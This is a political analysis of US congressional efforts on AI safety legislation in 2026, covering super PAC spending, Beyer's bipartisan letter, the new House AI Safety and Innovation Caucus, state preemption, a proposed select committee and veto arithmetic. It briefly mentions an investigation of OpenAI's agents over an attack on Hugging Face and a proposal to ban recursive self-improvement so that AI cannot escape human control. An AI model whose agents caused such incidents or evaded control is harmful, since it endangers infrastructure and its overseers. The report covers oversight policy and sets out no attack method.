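Leading the Future, a super PAC (a political committee that can raise and spend unlimited sums), had $100 million to promote the AI industry. It spent more than $8 million in a congressional primary to defeat Alex Bores, who wrote New York's AI safety law, according to Truthout's *Democrats Backed by Industry Super PACs Are Writing the Party’s AI Plan*. The PAC's donors include Greg Brockman of OpenAI and the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz.

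Leading the Future also endorsed Gottheimer in April 2026. By November he was calling for mandatory government reviews of powerful models, so the endorsement evidently did not stop him. It might still have affected how strict a bill he was willing to write, which a list of sponsors would not show.

Some groups that help build partnerships also limit what the partners can offer each other. Bolden reports in *50+ Advocacy Groups Urge Schumer And Jeffries To Freeze Big Tech Allies* that, two days after the election, more than 50 groups asked Democratic leaders to give key committee chairs only to members who reject industry super PAC money and federal preemption of stronger state laws. Americans for Responsible Innovation and Encode were among the organisers. Preemption was the concession that brought Obernolte and Trahan together.

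### The letter of 15 September

Seven Democrats and three Republicans in the House signed Don Beyer's letter. The Democrats were Beyer, Trahan, Lieu, Sara Jacobs, Gabe Amo of Rhode Island, Valerie Foushee of North Carolina and Veronica Escobar of Texas. The Republicans were Obernolte, Scott Franklin of Florida and Brian Fitzpatrick of Pennsylvania.

They wrote to Johnson and to Hakeem Jeffries, the Democratic leader, asking for "joint leadership on an urgent Congressional response". They wanted the House to immediately take up bills on AI oversight, security and transparency, with a focus on protecting critical infrastructure and the financial system. As evidence, they cited the investigation of OpenAI's agents and the disclosures by Anthropic and Meta, which they called warning shots, and they wrote that Congress "may not receive another".

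In the accounts by MeriTalk and FedScoop, the signers did not ask for a vote on any particular bill, probably so that all ten would sign. Obernolte and Trahan had one bill and Lieu had another, and a colleague might have refused to sign a request for a vote on either.

They pointed instead to dozens of bipartisan AI bills that committees had already reported and the House could have voted on that week. These did not include the FRONTIER Act or the AI Kill Switch Act, which were still in committee. Even if Johnson had agreed at once, he would mostly have brought up bills on other AI subjects.

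He did not agree. WYSO reported that on the date of the letter he called on the leading AI companies to slow down on their own if they wanted to. Jeffries had demanded immediate action the day before. The letter became public on 16 September. Johnson then cancelled Thursday's votes, so the House began its election recess a day early.

### The AI Safety and Innovation Caucus

Two months later, on 19 November, Beyer, Nathaniel Moran and George Whitesides, a California Democrat, launched the House AI Safety and Innovation Caucus. A caucus is a voluntary group of members with a common interest, and it can't mark up bills or issue subpoenas.

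*Reps. Whitesides, Moran, and Beyer Launch First Congressional Caucus Focused on AI* (Office of Rep. George Whitesides, 2026) lists 19 Democrats and seven Republicans as founding members besides the three co-chairs, or 21 Democrats and eight Republicans with the co-chairs included. Moran is a Republican, although an Associated Press report carried by WFTV called all three founders Democrats.

*Lawmakers launch new AI safety caucus amid rising security concerns* (Smalley, 2026) calls the number of Republicans in the caucus notable, given how firmly the White House opposes regulation. Three of the eight (Mike Kennedy, Celeste Maloy and Blake Moore) are from Utah, which has only four House seats. Utah Republicans had already argued over Doug Fiefia's state AI safety bill. This may have made it easier for the three to join, though they may simply have recruited one another.

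The caucus plans to write bills and endorse existing bipartisan ones, keep congressional offices informed, and raise the subject in public. It also wants to give members who aren't on the relevant committees a way to contribute. That would help Moran, whose bill went to the Homeland Security Committee.

After a serious incident, the caucus would bring developers, independent experts and officials together to brief members quickly. But a quick briefing may come before any independent investigation is finished. METR published its investigation of the attack on Hugging Face about five weeks after OpenAI disclosed the attack, so a briefing in the first week would have relied largely on what OpenAI and Hugging Face chose to tell members. The caucus could not have made either company attend or hand over records.

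Endorsing a bill will be harder than holding a briefing, because the founding members disagree about what Congress should do:

- Casar wants to ban superintelligence and pause work on the largest models. Whitesides wants "smart, targeted solutions" and called the choice between doing nothing and banning AI altogether a false one.
- Trahan wants states to be free to go beyond federal rules. Obernolte had not accepted this by 1 December.
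- Lieu and Moran would give the power to shut down a model to the homeland security secretary, and Obernolte and Trahan would give it to the commerce secretary.

Still, the sponsors of nearly every 2026 House bill in the table now belong to the same caucus, although Lawler is not among its founders. Its members also include six of the ten signers of Beyer's letter, as well as Jacobs and Maloy, who wrote the November outline with Beyer. The caucus could begin with incident reporting, which appears in several of its members' bills and doesn't require agreement on a ban.

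Voters' distrust of both parties gives these members a reason to seek partners across the aisle. Smalley cites polling in which 43 per cent of voters said they trusted neither party to manage AI properly.

### Preemption, party leaders and the White House

In 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill, according to The Dispatch's *GOP Lawmakers Wage Tug-of-War Over AI Regulation*. Only Thom Tillis voted to keep the ban. Seventeen Republican governors and a bipartisan group of 40 state attorneys general had opposed it.

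There was less agreement than that vote suggests. The 99 included Cruz, the ban's main champion in the Senate, who said soon afterwards that it would "absolutely" come back. House Republicans later tried and failed to attach a similar ban to the annual defence bill, according to Semafor's *Debatable*. In December 2025 Trump ordered federal agencies to sue states over "onerous" AI laws and limit those states' access to some federal funds, as Roll Call's *White House holds back on national AI framework specifics* (2026) explains.

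Some Republicans are closer to Trahan's current position than to Trump's. Cynthia Lummis of Wyoming, a member of the Senate Commerce Committee, told Semafor that Congress should set a national floor and let states go further. Obernolte told a hearing in January 2026 that there should be "a federal lane" and "a state lane", and that Congress should mark the boundary first. Trahan and Obernolte could still agree on a federal ceiling for rules on model design and a federal floor for everything else, but the advocacy groups that wrote to Democratic leaders would probably object.

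Party leaders had little reason to help before the election. WYSO reported that Republicans had not agreed on an approach and that Democrats seemed ready to wait because they expected to win at least one chamber. A bipartisan bill would have forced Johnson to choose between members of his own party, and Democrats could hope for better terms in January.

The White House also affects partnerships because most of these bills would give new powers to officials Trump appoints. In November a series of failures stopped American flights for hours and disrupted services at Microsoft and JPMorgan Chase. Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin suggested that AI was to blame, citing someone in the technology industry he would not name. Freedom Bunker reports that the transportation secretary had already traced the flight stoppage to a router upgrade, and that Microsoft blamed a network upgrade.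 Under the AI Kill Switch Act, Mullin would decide whether a model had caused an incident serious enough to justify shutting it down. Members of either party might want a judge to check his evidence before a shutdown.

### The fight over a select committee

A select committee on AI could give partners from both parties a permanent place to work together. Lieu privately suggested a bipartisan one to Democratic leaders before the election, according to Solender. Hickenlooper (2026) proposed one for the Senate in a letter, saying he wanted it to have real power and resources but to "complement" the existing committees. He also asked the next Democratic leader to consider banning recursive self-improvement, so that AI systems could not advance beyond human control.

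Committee chairs have a practical reason to resist a new committee with power over AI, because it would take some of their control over hearings and markups. Lau and colleagues cite a Semafor report that some incoming House chairs were lobbying against the new committee to protect their jurisdictions. In October, Jeffries had declined to rule out creating one.

A select committee that could not approve bills would threaten the chairs less and might still be useful. The House committee on competition with China, where Moran heard Beall testify, brought Republicans and Democrats together to hear witnesses they might otherwise have missed.

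However, Hickenlooper's case for his committee could put Republicans off, because he told his colleagues that it would help make Democrats "the party Americans trust". A Republican invited to join might reasonably wonder whether its purpose was to write laws or to help Democrats win the 2028 election. Giving each party the same number of seats, as on an ethics committee, would reduce that suspicion, but the majority seldom gives up its advantage.

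The House could settle the matter soon. According to National Law Review's *Congressional Oversight Following the Midterm Elections* (2026), party leaders decide informally whether to create select committees, and the House then adopts their decision in the rules package it passes when the new Congress meets.

### What the November election changed

From 3 January 2027 Democrats will hold at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, counting the two independents who vote with them. The Rio Times' *Who Will Chair Congress's Key Committees* (2026) reports that they took nine Senate seats from Republicans. Jeffries won his party's nomination for speaker by 251 votes to 11, so the next speaker will almost certainly be someone who has called for action on AI.

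Several of the people in this account will have more power. House Democrats promoted Lieu to caucus chair. Zoe Lofgren of California is seeking to lead the House Science Committee, according to House Science Committee Democrats' *Ranking Member Lofgren Announces She Will Seek Chair of House Science Committee* (2026). She is a founding member of the safety caucus. In the Senate, Dick Durbin of Illinois is retiring, so Sheldon Whitehouse of Rhode Island is expected to chair the Judiciary Committee, on which Hawley and Blumenthal sit.

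A partnership between two members can end when one of them leaves Congress. Ken Buck, the lead Republican on the 2023 nuclear bill, left in 2024, and Romney followed in January 2025. No Republican appears to have taken up either man's bill since.

Democrats can investigate without Republican votes. House Democratic committee leaders have already asked five frontier AI companies to tell Congress about safety incidents within 48 hours of detecting them, according to National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?* (2026). So far this is only a request, but in January the same members will be able to hold hearings and issue subpoenas.

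Passing a law is different. In the House, Democrats can lose 41 of their own votes and still reach the 218 that make a majority. But even if every Democrat supports a bill, and every member votes, they will need:

- 60 − 56 = 4 Republicans to end debate in the Senate;
- 67 − 56 = 11 Republicans to override a veto in the Senate;
- 290 − 259 = 31 Republicans to override a veto in the House.

Hawley, Jerry Moran, Jim Banks and Ted Cruz look like attainable Republican partners. All four will still be in the Senate, and each has sponsored a bill on extreme AI risk, negotiated one or pressed the Pentagon about that risk. But Cruz insists on dealing with state laws, while Hawley mainly wants companies to pay for the damage they cause. A bill that satisfied Cruz might lose more Democratic votes than it gained Republican ones.

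Overriding a veto would be much harder. At least 12 House Republicans signed Beyer's letter, joined the caucus, or sponsored or cosponsored one of the 2026 bills. Even if all of them won re-election in November and voted to override, Democrats could still be 19 votes short.

The president's signature therefore matters more than the size of the Democratic majority. National Law Review expects bills he opposes to need bipartisan support or to be attached to legislation that Congress has to pass, such as the defence bill. Trump could veto that too, but Congress might override him. He vetoed the defence bill in December 2020, partly because it did not repeal Section 230, and Congress overrode the veto within ten days.
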